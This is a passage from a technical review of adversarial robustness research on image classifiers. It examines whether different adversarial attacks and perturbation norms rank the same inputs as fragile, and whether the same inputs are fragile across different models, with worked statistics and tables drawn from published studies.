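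Averaged over images, the Boundary Attack finds perturbations about as small as those of gradient-based attacks. Its typical squared change per pixel on MNIST was 0.0036, compared with 0.0022 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.0043 for DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface. Two attacks with the same average can still rank the images quite differently. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) shows a CIFAR-10 ship whose label most attacks changed to "airplane", while the paper's own attack changed it to "dog" with a much smaller perturbation.

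No one seems to have published a rank correlation between decision-based and gradient-based distances. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) comes closest. It compares PGD with the Boundary Attack on several versions of a network, but uses only one image, so it can't show whether the two attacks rank images in the same order. Five steps of PGD always found a smaller perturbation than 1,000 steps of the Boundary Attack. On one version, the Boundary Attack's perturbation was about 300 times larger, so it had probably not come close to the smallest perturbation when it stopped.

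The samples are small because some attacks take a lot of computation. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) ran gradient-based attacks on whole test sets but used only 300 random images per dataset for the slower attacks. That would still be enough for a useful answer, since an observed rho of 0.85 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.81 to 0.88.

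There is more evidence on score-based attacks, which use the model's class scores but not its gradients. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) tested two of them, NES and AutoZOOM, on the same 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and at most 4,000 queries to the model per image. On a normally trained network, where each attack had to produce one particular wrong label, NES succeeded on 98.8% of images and AutoZOOM on 92.9%. On an adversarially trained network, where any wrong label would do, AutoZOOM did better, succeeding on 64.3% of images compared with 38.1% for NES.

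The success rates on the adversarially trained network are far enough apart that the two attacks must disagree on many images. AutoZOOM must have succeeded on at least 262 images where NES failed, and kappa cannot exceed 0.51 even if AutoZOOM succeeded on every image that NES did. The same images may still be fragile under both attacks, because NES may have failed only by running out of queries. Ranking the images by distance might still show agreement.

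### Adversarially trained networks

Attacks may agree more on undefended networks, because even simple attacks get close to the decision boundary there. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports the average L2 distance between original images and the adversarial examples found by several attacks. These include the paper's own attack, FAB, which approximates the boundary by a flat surface while staying close to the original image. On an MNIST network with ordinary training, DeepFool averaged 1.13, Carlini–Wagner 1.01 and FAB 1.00. On one adversarially trained against L-infinity perturbations, DeepFool averaged 4.95, Carlini–Wagner 1.76 and FAB 1.12.

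If DeepFool overshot by the same amount on every image, its ranking of the images would not change. But its average is more than four times FAB's, so the ranking could change much more. Adversarial training does not always produce such a large gap. On a CIFAR-10 network trained the same way, the three averages were 0.96, 0.74 and 0.73.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, measured FAB distances on 32 adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As a check, they compared robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, to the share of correctly classified images with a FAB distance above 8/255. The two figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack includes a version of FAB, so it should also break most of the images that FAB breaks. The close totals suggest that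 the other attacks in the suite break few additional images, though this is inferred from totals, not from an image-by-image comparison.

Ngnawé and colleagues ranked individual images twice, once by FAB distance and once by the gap between the network's two highest class scores on the unmodified image. On 30 of the networks, Kendall's tau was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the two rankings agreed on 84% to 93% of pairs. Computing the score gap involves no search, so this agreement cannot come from two attacks making the same search errors. On the other two networks, tau was only 0.28 and 0.43, which could be due to errors in either the score gap or FAB.

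*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, November 2026) provides more direct, per-image evidence. On adversarially trained networks, PGD and AutoAttack put images in almost the same order. The last two attacks in AutoAttack, FAB and Square, also broke no images that the first two, both refinements of PGD, had missed. Square is a score-based attack that doesn't use gradients, so this is some evidence that gradient-based attacks also break the images that gradient-free attacks can break. It isn't evidence of the reverse, because AutoAttack runs its later attacks only on images that survived the earlier ones. Square might have broken far fewer images than the first two attacks if it had run alone.

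Pan also documents sharp disagreement between FGSM and ten-step PGD. Some developers save time by using a single-step attack such as FGSM in adversarial training, which can cause a sudden failure called catastrophic overfitting. In one run, accuracy under PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data, while the network continued to resist FGSM. Pan counts a failure as catastrophic overfitting only if FGSM accuracy stays above 30%, so PGD must have succeeded where FGSM failed on more than 29% of the images. Kappa would be close to 0 because PGD succeeded on nearly every image.

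Two versions of PGD can disagree in the same way. After the collapse, accuracy under a three-step version rose to 86%, while the ten-step version caused the network to misclassify most images. The high correlations between FGSM and stronger attacks on undefended networks therefore do not hold for every network.

### Other tasks

Attacks can agree much less outside image classification. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports a rank correlation below 0.2 between two attacks on text classifiers, on two datasets. A study of object detection, the closest recent counterpart to the work of Raina and Gales, found an intermediate level of agreement.

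Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, attacked a detector that locates people in street scenes. They used PGD and TOG, a gradient-based attack that lowers the detector's scores for whether a region contains an object. For each image, they counted the steps until at least one person disappeared from the output, up to 500. The step count measures effort, not adversarial distance, so an image could need many steps because the search goes badly, even if the boundary is close.

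On BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, the two attacks had 70.57% of their hardest fifth of images in common. On EventPed, a pedestrian dataset, they had 80.21% in common. Chance would give 20%, and correcting for chance gives kappas of 0.63 and 0.75. Both overlaps are within the 68% to 83% range that the correlations on CIFAR-10 would imply for the most robust fifth.

Over the whole set of BDD100K images, however, agreement must be lower. Xu and colleagues devised a score that uses the detector's gradient and curvature to predict attack effort before any attack begins. Its Spearman correlation with the number of steps was 0.975 for PGD but only 0.607 for TOG. If both correlations cover the same images, the correlation between PGD's and TOG's step counts must lie between 0.42 and 0.77. Even the highest value in that range is below every correlation that Raina and Gales found.

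The disagreement seems to be greatest among images that are easy to attack, where Xu and colleagues saw the most scatter in TOG's step counts. The number of people in the scene may also contribute. On BDD100K, the score's correlation with TOG fell from 0.74 for images with one person to 0.50 for images with three, while its correlation with PGD stayed at about 0.98. Xu and colleagues suggest that TOG's step count depends on interactions among several people, whereas their score reflects only the most vulnerable person. On EventPed, though, the correlation with TOG rose slightly with the number of people, from 0.68 to 0.75.

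## Why would different attacks agree, and when do they stop agreeing?

Close to an image, a network may behave almost like a linear classifier, for which every norm ranks the inputs in the same order. This could explain the high correlations on undefended networks without reference to how typical the images are.

### Linear classifiers

A two-class linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The sign of the result, w·x + b, gives the label. A perturbation δ changes the result by w·δ, so an attack needs the smallest δ that brings the result to zero.

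The best way to do that depends on the norm. With an L-infinity budget of ε, the attack moves every pixel by ε, which changes the result by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With an L2 budget, it moves each pixel in proportion to its weight, and the change is ε times the Euclidean length of w. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels, and there the attack does best by spending the whole budget on the pixel with the largest weight. In each case the change is ε times a norm of w, which mathematicians call the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. The adversarial distance is therefore

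distance in norm p = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

For a linear classifier, an input's distance to the decision boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by the dual norm of the weights. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are each other's. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* that the divisor depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. Changing the norm therefore multiplies all the distances by one constant and does not change their order.

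In the four-pixel classifier the weights are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and their L1, L2 and L-infinity norms are 4, 2 and 1. Dividing the first image's result of 0.3 by these norms gives the L-infinity and L2 distances from before, 0.075 and 0.15, and an L1 distance of 0.3. An image with a result of 0.8 is 2.67 times as far from the boundary in all three norms, and attacks that found these distances exactly would have a rank correlation of 1. (The derivation ignores the limits on pixel values. An attack cannot darken a pixel that is already black, so real distances can depart a little from the formula even for a linear classifier.)

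Perfect agreement here provides very little information about the images, because the order comes from w·x + b, and different weights give a different order. The classifier that compares the top row with the bottom row computes −0.1 for the first image, which puts the image 0.025 from that boundary in L-infinity, a third of its distance from the other classifier's boundary.

### Curved boundaries

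A deep network has a curved boundary, but a flat surface may approximate it well near any one image. The margin is the score of the network's answer minus the score of the runner-up, and its gradient g plays the part of the weights:

distance in norm p ≈ margin / ‖g‖_q

Each input now has its own divisor, so the norms can disagree. Take two inputs with two pixels each.

| Input | Margin | Gradient | L1 distance | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
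|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.2 | (0.7, 0.7) | 1.71 | 1.21 | 0.86 |

B is more robust than A in L1 and L2 but more fragile in L-infinity. B's margin depends equally on both pixels, and an L-infinity attack can change the second pixel as much as the first without increasing the perturbation's norm. A's margin depends on only one pixel, so changing the other doesn't help the attack. For the same reason, when a single input has several rival classes, the nearest one may differ between L2 and L-infinity.

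How often the order changes depends on how much images differ in how evenly their gradients are spread across pixel values. Under the approximation, an input's L2 distance divided by its L-infinity distance equals ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂. This ratio is 1 when the margin depends on a single pixel value and √n when it depends equally on all n of them, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. If most images have similarly spread gradients, the ratio is nearly constant and the two norms give nearly the same order. Even if the ratio varied independently of the L2 distance, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for the log ratio and 0.5 for the log L2 distance, the correlation between the logs of the two distances would be 0.96.

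Worse cases are easy to construct. Göpfert and colleagues use a parabola as the boundary and place points around it, all at an L2 distance of exactly 1 but at various L1 and L-infinity distances. An L2 attack would need the same size of perturbation for every point, while an L-infinity attack would need larger perturbations for some points than for others. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) has a high-dimensional counterpart, in which two classes lie on concentric spheres. It proves that the boundary that is most robust in L-infinity differs from the one that is most robust in L2, and that with the L-infinity boundary an L2 perturbation of order 1/√d can be enough to change the predicted class, where d is the number of dimensions.

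Real networks seem to be closer to the linear case, at least after adversarial training. On 30 of the 32 networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, ranking images by margin alone gave much the same order as ranking them by measured L-infinity distance, which would be unlikely if the divisor varied a lot between images. The network's last layer is linear, so its contribution to the divisor can be calculated exactly, and correcting for it raised Kendall's tau by at most 0.04. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions that lead towards the boundary.

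Both exceptions came from training methods designed to increase the distances themselves. In these cases the margin predicted distance poorly, but the network's internal encoding of an image still contained the missing information. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict distance from the encoding, using 5,000 images with measured distances. Its predictions raised tau from 0.28 to 0.57 in one case and from 0.43 to 0.62 in the other.

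### Signal, error and shared error

Even in a single norm, attacks disagree because their searches are imperfect. The model of random overshoots from the discussion of rank correlations works better on a logarithmic scale, because overshoots are more naturally proportions than fixed amounts:

log(measured distance) = log(true distance) + error

An attack can only overestimate the distance, so the average error is positive, but adding the same amount to every logarithm does not affect a correlation. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true distances, the expected correlation between two attacks is the variance of the true log distances divided by the total variance. With standard deviations of 0.5 for the true log distances and 0.15 for each attack's errors, that is

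0.5² / (0.5² + 0.15²) = 0.25 / 0.2725 ≈ 0.92

These values are moderate. A standard deviation of 0.5 means a typical robust image is about 1.6 times as far from the boundary as an average one, and 0.15 means errors of roughly 15%. With the same spread of true distances and bell-shaped distributions, error levels between about 0.11 and 0.22 would reproduce all the correlations that Raina and Gales found on CIFAR-10. Such correlations can arise from a wide spread of distances and attacks that search reasonably well, without any special property of robust images.

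In this model, each attack correlates at 0.96 with the truth, higher than the 0.92 between the attacks. But the 0.96 depends on the attacks' errors being independent, and two attacks that follow the same gradients from the same starting image may well overshoot on the same images. Suppose both attacks' measurements also contain a shared error, which varies from image to image but is identical for the two attacks.

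| Standard deviation of the shared error | Correlation between the attacks | Correlation of each attack with the true distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

As the shared error grows, the attacks agree more and both become less accurate. A reader cannot tell from the correlation between the attacks which row of the table applies.

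*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) reports an extreme case. On an MNIST network trained against L-infinity attacks, gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks mostly failed, but attacks that do not use gradients succeeded, which is a sign of gradient masking.

In measurement theory, reliability is the consistency of repeated measurements, and validity is how well they capture the intended quantity. Two thermometers above the same radiator are reliable because they rise and fall together, but neither is a valid measure of the room's temperature. Agreement between attacks is evidence of reliability. It is evidence of validity only to the extent that the attacks have different weaknesses, so a correlation of 0.85 between PGD and an attack that uses only labels would be stronger evidence of validity than a correlation of 0.95 between PGD and FGSM.

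Running more attacks of the same kind doesn't solve this. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combine several attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, and score each combination against the smallest distances that any attack in their pool can find. Their largest combinations averaged 99.57% in L-infinity on 13 networks they had not used to choose the combinations. A high score shows that a combination nearly matches the best results of the whole pool. However, every attack in the pool relies on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool does not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients.

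Even if attacks measured adversarial distance perfectly, a second question of validity would remain, because norms are only a proxy for visibility. Göpfert and colleagues note that visibility depends on the image as well as the size of the change. A faint pattern that stands out against a clear sky may be invisible in gravel. Two exact L-infinity attacks would rank a sky image and a gravel image in the same order, but that order could be wrong about which image needs the more visible change.

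### Changing the type of perturbation

Attacks of different types are less likely to share errors, and comparing them tests the linear explanation. If two types rank the inputs identically, every input that resists the more damaging attack also resists the other. The share of inputs that resist both, often called union accuracy, then equals the lower of the two robust accuracies. If union accuracy is lower than that, some inputs resist the more damaging attack but not the other, so the two types rank the inputs differently.

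A small shortfall can result from the budgets alone, so this has to be checked before interpreting it. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 2/255 has an L2 size of 0.43. Every perturbation within an L-infinity budget of 2/255 is therefore also within an L2 budget of 0.5, and an image that resists all perturbations in the L2 budget must also resist all those in the L-infinity budget. With the usual L1 and L-infinity budgets, neither contains the other. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) checked adversarial examples at its chosen budgets and found that none made by L1 attacks fell within the L-infinity budget and none made by L-infinity attacks fell within the L1 budget, so the two kinds of attack use different perturbations even when they break the same image.

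Tramèr and Boneh measured networks' resistance to L-infinity and L1 perturbations, separately and together, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with budgets of 4/255 and 2000/255. They also paired L-infinity perturbations with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. They trained some networks against one type of attack and others against whichever type did more damage to each image. The kappas in the table are calculated from their figures and exclude images that the network misclassifies before any attack.

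| Trained against | Second type | Resist L-infinity | Resist second type | Resist both | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | L1 | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| L1 | L1 | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| The worse of the two | L1 | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| L-infinity | Rotation and shift | 71.0% | 8.9% | 8.7% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
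| The worse of the two | Rotation and shift | 69.6% | 75.2% | 65.7% | 0.59 | 0.83 |

For L1 and L-infinity, the results are close to what a common order would produce. The shortfall is 0, 3 and 14 images out of 1,000. In the first row, every image that resisted L1 also resisted L-infinity, and kappa is only 0.12 because the L1 budget did far more damage to that network. With rotations and shifts, the shortfall on the network trained on both types rises to 39 images, and kappa is well below its ceiling.

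Tramèr and Boneh conclude that for most images their models resist either all the perturbation types or none, and they suggest that some images, perhaps the prototypical ones, are inherently easier to classify robustly. Their conclusion holds for the network trained on both L1 and L-infinity perturbations, where 94% of images resist both or neither, compared with 54% if resistance to one type were independent of resistance to the other. But for the network trained against L-infinity alone, the figure is 45%. The share of images that resist all or none therefore depends on the training and the budgets, not just on the images. The common order does appear in both networks, but a nearly linear model would also produce a common order, even without prototypical images.

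Tramèr and Boneh tested local linearity more directly with an attack that mixes two types of perturbation, using a fraction of one type's budget and the remaining fraction of the other's. Against a linear classifier, a mixture of two norm-bounded perturbations can't beat the better of the two, because its effect is a weighted average of theirs. Letting the attack mix L1 and L-infinity lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing L-infinity with rotations and shifts lowered it from 65.7% to 56.0%, and lowered accuracy on MNIST from 83.8% to 62.6%. They had proved that this second combination can be stronger than either type alone even for a linear classifier, since a rotation moves pixels instead of adding something to them, and the dual-norm formula does not cover rotations.

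### Conflicts between types

In the same work, Tramèr and Boneh prove a seemingly contrary result, that some pairs of perturbation types are mutually exclusive, meaning no model can do better than guessing on average across the two. In their example, each input has one feature that usually equals the label, +1 or −1, and d other features that are very noisy but lean slightly towards the label, by an amount η proportional to 1/√d.

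A classifier that uses only the first feature resists every L-infinity perturbation smaller than 1, but an L1 perturbation of size 1 can change its prediction. Changing the prediction of a classifier that adds up the noisy features takes an L1 perturbation of order √d on average, because the attack must shift a large sum. But an L-infinity perturbation of 2η can shift all the features at once, so that on average they favor the wrong class. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can have an average error below 50% against an L-infinity budget of 2η and an L1 budget of 2.

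Both of these classifiers are linear, so for each one, L1 and L-infinity give the same ranking of inputs by fragility. The choice of norm can change which model is more robust without changing which of a given model's inputs are most fragile, because the divisor ‖w‖_q in the formula is the same for all inputs of one linear model but differs between models. Scionis and colleagues found this kind of disagreement between models when they ranked 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks. A network trained against L-infinity attacks came first in L-infinity, but 14th in L1, 16th in L2 and 13th in L0, which counts how many pixels change. These rankings compare networks, so they aren't evidence that the norms would rank one network's images differently.

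For the same reason, experiments on whether training against one type of attack protects against another give only indirect evidence about whether attacks succeed on the same inputs. The largest early study, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), ran 32 attacks of five types on networks trained on a hundred ImageNet classes. The types were L-infinity, L2, L1, changes to the image's JPEG encoding, and elastic deformations, which bend the image slightly. Compared with L-infinity training, L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against L-infinity attacks and higher accuracy against all the others. Training against large elastic deformations improved resistance to them but reduced resistance to every other type.

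A single perturbation budget can mislead, so Kang and colleagues used six or seven for each attack type, each double the last. They recommend that the smallest budget have little effect and that the largest either substantially reduce accuracy even after adversarial training or be enough to confuse a person. When they deliberately chose ranges of unequal strength, L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they were.

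*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) extended the comparison to 21 attacks, starting from a CIFAR-10 network already robust to L-infinity attacks. Some of the 21 were semantic attacks, which alter meaningful properties of an image instead of adding a small pattern. Training against norm-bounded attacks improved resistance to most semantic attacks, but training against most semantic attacks weakened resistance to norm-bounded ones. This asymmetry is another sign that protection and overlap are different quantities, because measures of overlap such as kappa and rank correlation are symmetric between two attacks on one model.

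### Newer multi-norm results

In more recent networks, too, the share of images on which a network resists every attack type is only slightly below its share for the strongest type alone. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) fine-tuned networks that already resisted L-infinity attacks to resist L1 and L2 attacks as well. Its largest CIFAR-10 network resisted L-infinity on 54.7% of images, L2 on 74.6% and L1 on 57.9%, and it resisted all three on 53.3%. If resistance to L1 and to L-infinity were independent among the images the network classifies correctly, it would resist both on only about 35% of all images. Kappa for these two types must be at least 0.86. On ImageNet, an image transformer resisted L-infinity on 35.7% of images, L2 on 50.2% and L1 on 30.0%, and it resisted all three on 29.1%.

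Some of this agreement comes from the training. Jiang and Singh add a term to the loss that in effect trains the network to resist both types of attack on the same images. For images on which the network resists one type, the term pushes its output under the second type towards its output under the first. An earlier method without this term, which alternates at random between L1 and L-infinity attacks, still gives a kappa of at least 0.78 on the same network, so the term can't account for most of the agreement. However, both methods train on both types, so the high agreement may not carry over to a network trained in the ordinary way.

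Later work has raised union accuracy but has added little information about individual images. *S2O* (2026) improved on Jiang and Singh's results at two further sets of budgets by adding a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each image to a suitable mixture of specialised subnetworks, reached a union accuracy of 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on a hundred classes of ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, 28.4% of images resisted L1 attacks, so about a tenth of all images resisted L1 but fell to L2 or L-infinity. Whether those images break the common order depends on how many images resisted the more damaging of the other two types.

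The evidence supports a common order of difficulty among inputs across norm-bounded perturbations, and a weaker one when rotations are included. It also fits Liu and colleagues' qualification that an input's difficulty is intrinsic only for a given attack. The evidence still lacks a rank correlation between distances in different norms on adversarially trained networks. Union accuracy is not a substitute because it tests the order at only one set of budgets.

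### Breaking one input for different reasons

Two attacks can succeed on the same image by exploiting different weaknesses. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial examples come from brittle features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can add or remove. People do not rely on these patterns, so the altered image looks unchanged to them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that many adversarial examples instead exploit "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one trained network that correspond to no useful pattern in the data.

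To tell them apart, Crawford and colleagues train four more networks with the same design and data but different random starting weights. These should learn much the same features as the original, but each should have its own blind spots. The researchers average the four networks' outputs, measure how far the average moves between the source image and the adversarial example, and divide that distance by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means the perturbation changed the four networks' answer about as much as swapping the image for a real member of the other class would. A score near 0 means the perturbation barely changed their answer, which indicates a bug.

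They used 100-step PGD to make adversarial examples for three CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally, one trained adversarially, and one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples with a score below 0.10.

| L-infinity budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
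|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

With small perturbation budgets, most successes on the ordinary network are bugs, while with larger budgets PGD almost always alters features. Sharpness-aware training removes many of the bugs but leaves the features as brittle as before. The average L-infinity perturbation needed to change the features was 0.013 with or without sharpness-aware training, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

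A score based on other networks might measure only transfer, so Crawford and colleagues looked for further differences. They used PGD to make one ordinary set of adversarial examples and another built so that it did not transfer to the four networks. They then applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used to train the attacked network. In the ordinary set, 95.1% of examples kept the wrong label that the attack had targeted. In the non-transferring set, only 3.9% did, and 85.7% returned to their original label.

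A second check used adversarial examples, each with its wrong label, to train new networks. When the wrong labels were random, networks trained on normal adversarial examples reached 62.0% accuracy on unmodified test images, so the perturbations must have contained information about the classes. Networks trained on non-transferring examples reached 11.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Crawford and colleagues caution that the two kinds of adversarial example probably lie on a continuum, and that their score may fail where repeated training runs produce very different networks.

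Their figures imply that a single image can often be broken in both ways. On the ordinary network, a budget of 1/255 lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 66.5%. Nearly two thirds of the successes were bugs, or roughly one test image in six. With a budget of 8/255, PGD broke more than 99% of images, and almost none of the successes were bugs. Nearly all the images that had bugs at the smaller budget must therefore also have an adversarial example based on brittle features, somewhat further away than the bug.

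The shares of bugs in the table come only from PGD, but they imply that two attacks can succeed on the same image by exploiting different weaknesses. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation, such as Carlini–Wagner, tends to stop once it has exploited a bug, while PGD with a budget of 8/255 usually goes further and changes the features. Kappa counts the image as an agreement because both attacks succeed, even though retraining the network from a new random start would probably remove the bug but not the weakness PGD exploited.

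Bugs also complicate the signal-and-error model. The distance to a bug is a real property of the network, not a measurement error. Several accurate attacks could therefore agree perfectly on a ranking that partly reflects chance effects of one training run. Running more attacks on the same network would never reveal this, but testing a second network would.

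## Are the same inputs fragile for different models?

If robustness is a property of the input, the order of inputs from fragile to robust should stay the same when the model changes. Agreement between attacks on one network cannot test this, because all the attacks are working against the same decision boundary. Some experiments use different models, but most of them measure something other than adversarial distance, and many compare closely related networks.

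### Transfer counts on ImageNet

Ozbulak and colleagues compared the widest range of model designs. They used the 19,025 ImageNet validation images (38% of the set) that all seven of their models classify correctly. AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are convolutional networks, which combine local patterns in an image. ViT-B and ViT-L are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate every patch to every other.

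The researchers attacked each image on each of seven models with PGD, Carlini–Wagner and MI-FGSM, a relative of PGD that adds up past gradients to keep the search direction steady. PGD and MI-FGSM could change each pixel value by up to 38/255, nearly five times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. After every step, they checked whether the perturbed image also fooled any of the other six models. This gives 42 ordered pairs of attacked and tested models, so an image's transfer count for one attack ranges from 0 to 42.

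The average count was about 9 for PGD, 6 for Carlini–Wagner and 28 for MI-FGSM. Ozbulak and colleagues averaged each image's counts over the three attacks and found 585 images below 5 and 1,743 above 25. Chance would not produce so many extremes, so something about the images must make perturbations transfer more or less easily. Suppose instead that all the images were alike, and that each of the 21 perturbations made for an image (three attacks on seven models) independently fooled either all six other models or none. The counts would then vary widely by chance, but at the observed success rates fewer than 100 images would fall below 5 and fewer than 100 above 25.

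However, a transfer count measures something different from adversarial distance. An image can be fragile for all seven models and still have a low count if each model needs a different perturbation. Ozbulak and colleagues found only a mild negative correlation between an image's count and the size of the smallest perturbation that transferred.

They also altered the images without attacking them, by adding uniform noise, Gaussian noise or the same amount to every pixel value. They call the last a change in contrast, though it is closer to a change in brightness. All three stayed within 38/255. At least one of these changes altered at least one model's answer on 9,615 images, about half. Each image had many chances to land in this half, since it faced seven models, 76 brightness shifts and repeated samples of noise. Even so, adversarial examples made from this half transferred much more often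 than those made from the other half.

Noise is a useful check because it does not depend on any model's gradients, but it is a very inefficient way to reach a decision boundary. For a linear classifier, random noise that moves every pixel value up or down by ε typically shifts the output by ε times the L2 norm of the weights, while an attack shifts it by ε times their L1 norm. With 150,528 pixel values and weights of equal magnitude, the attack shifts the output 388 times as far. An image that noise can flip is therefore probably very close to some model's boundary.

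### The 12.5-point spread

The best-known figure from the same work is weaker evidence. Ozbulak and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of 1,000 images and recorded how often each set's adversarial examples transferred from one model to another. The highest and lowest success rates among the sets differed by up to 12.5 percentage points, which they took as a sign that results depend heavily on the choice of images.

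Random sampling would produce a spread of about this size whatever the images were like. For one attack and one pair of models, each image either transfers or does not, so the number of successes in a random set follows the same statistics as drawing coloured balls from an urn. At a success rate of 34%, the standard deviation for 1,000 images is

√(0.34 × 0.66 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 points

The highest and lowest of 10,000 draws typically lie about 3.85 standard deviations above and below the average. That puts them 11 to 12 points apart, or about 12 at a success rate of 50%. The spread would be the same if every image had an identical chance of transferring, so it can't show whether some images are more fragile than others. It also exaggerates how much results are likely to differ in practice, because two researchers who each drew a single random set of 1,000 images would usually get rates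 within about 4 points of each other.

Some of the detailed results don't fit random sampling. Carlini–Wagner examples tested on AlexNet transferred at rates from 6.1% to 18.2%, a spread of 12.1 points, when sampling alone should give about 8. After the researchers discarded the quarter of images with the most confident predictions and the quarter with the least, one spread fell to 7.6 points, when sampling alone should still have given more than 10. The cause is unclear, but neither spread supports a conclusion about individual images.

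We learn far more by sorting the images than by drawing them at random. Ozbulak and colleagues ranked them by the ratio of the second-highest class probability to the highest, which is near 0 for a confident prediction and near 1 when the top two classes are almost tied. The table gives PGD transfer rates for the 10% of images with the most confident predictions, all images, and the 10% with the least confident predictions. Each model is tested on adversarial examples from the other model whose examples fooled it most often.

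| Model tested | Model attacked | Most confident tenth | All images | Least confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ViT-L | 1.7% | 34.2% | 88.2% |
| SqueezeNet | AlexNet | 5.6% | 47.8% | 94.0% |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | 5.4% | 33.6% | 75.4% |
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 7.4% | 29.4% | 69.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 5.4% | 27.7% | 73.2% |
| ViT-B | ViT-L | 52.6% | 67.2% | 86.0% |
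| ViT-L | ViT-B | 27.5% | 44.7% | 72.8% |

Differences of 33 to 88 points are far too large to come from sampling error. They have the same sign for every model, although the effect is weakest between the two transformers, where attacks often transferred even on the images classified most confidently. Across all the images, the probability ratio correlated with the transfer count at 0.42 to 0.58 and with the perturbation size at −0.54 to −0.66, depending on the attack and the norm. Images that are close to being classified differently before any attack therefore tend to be easy to attack through another model too.

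None of the seven models was adversarially trained. The experiment also excluded any image that at least one model misclassified. This probably understates how much images vary in fragility, because the excluded images are likely to be among those the other models came closest to misclassifying.

### Ranking images by their loss under attack

Liu and colleagues approached the question through training. At each epoch, meaning each pass through the training data, they recorded the loss of every training image under attack, and then averaged these losses over the whole run. An image's difficulty score is its position in the resulting order:

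d(x) = share of images with a lower average loss + ½ · share with the same average loss

In the 2024 revision of the paper, the images with the highest loss have scores near 1, whereas in the first version they had scores near 0.

The score differs from adversarial distance because it also rises if the network is slow to learn an image or if the label is wrong. But another experiment suggests that the two are closely related. In instance-adaptive training, each image has its own perturbation budget, which grows when an attack on the image fails and shrinks when one succeeds. The final budget is a rough estimate of the image's adversarial distance. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.844 between these budgets and the scores, with larger budgets for images with lower loss.

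To see what the score depends on, they computed it twice under different conditions and took the average absolute difference between each image's two scores. Identical orders give 0 and reversed orders 0.5. For unrelated orders they state an expected value of 0.375, but it should be 1/3, the average gap between two random points on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences become easier to interpret as rank correlations. For a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation r, an average difference of D implies

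r = 2·cos(πD) − 1

and Spearman's rho is slightly lower than r. The table gives the main results for CIFAR-10. In the rows that name a training method, both the training and the loss used for the score follow that method, so "ordinary" means normal training and the loss on unmodified images.

| Orders compared | Average difference | Implied Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained for 100 and for 200 epochs | 0.023 | 0.99 |
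| ResNet-18 (100 epochs) and Wide ResNet-34 | 0.036 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary and FGSM training | 0.061 | 0.96 |
| Two runs of PGD training | 0.086 | 0.92 |
| FGSM and PGD training | 0.168 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary and PGD training | 0.171 | 0.70 |
| Unmodified images and images with altered contrast | 0.322 | 0.06 |

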